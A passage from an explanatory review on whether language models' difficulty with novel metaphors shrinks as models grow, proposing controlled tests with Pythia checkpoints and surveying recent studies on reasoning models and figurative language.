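A clean test would hold the following fixed while the number of parameters changes:

- the training text and its order
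- any later training to follow instructions
- the wording of the questions, the scoring method and how long a model may reason before answering
- the metaphors and answer options, with the usual controls for aptness, word frequency and literal readings

People would answer the same items, so that researchers could calculate an excess drop for each size.

The Pythia models that Momen and Zarrieß used already meet the requirement about training text. So far, researchers have used them to study how surprisal relates to metaphor novelty. Momen and colleagues had found that this relationship changed with model size in opposite directions on different kinds of data. Pythia models aren't trained to follow instructions, so likelihood scoring would suit them better than direct questions.

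Pythia's developers also saved copies of each model throughout its training, which researchers could use to avoid the problem of near-perfect scores. They could compare a copy of a small model with a copy of a large one from earlier in training that gets the same percentage of conventional metaphors right. If the large model still did better on novel metaphors, its ability with conventional ones could not explain the difference.

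If models score around 90 percent, researchers would need well over a thousand metaphors of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a novelty drop that shrinks from 8 points to 4. Giving every model the same items would reduce that number somewhat. Lai and colleagues' carefully matched set has only 104 of each kind.

### The newest models tested

The newest models tested on novel metaphors in the studies cited here are DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, released in January and March 2025. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which did not differ significantly from people on Fig-QA, are from 2024. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show the limits of current models.

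Some of the tested models reason at length before they answer. In the tests by Owers and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini was among the models that did significantly worse on negating similes than on intensifying ones. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 often listed the same substitutes for a novel metaphorical word whether or not it was given the sentence containing the word. Lan and colleagues found that newer models had difficulty with modern Chinese poems even in a "thinking" mode. These results show that reasoning does not remove every difficulty, but they don't show how much it helps. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same model on the same novel metaphors with reasoning switched on and off.

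Some studies of other figurative language include newer models. Almheiri and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on idioms. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and finds that translations of figurative language from Moroccan Arabic improve with model size within two families, Atlas-Chat and JAIS. Neither study can replace a test on novel metaphors, because a model may have learned the meaning of an established expression in training.

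Fig-QA has little room left to show progress, and its sentences have been public since 2022. To test whether the newest models still lose accuracy on novel metaphors, researchers will need harder, unpublished examples.
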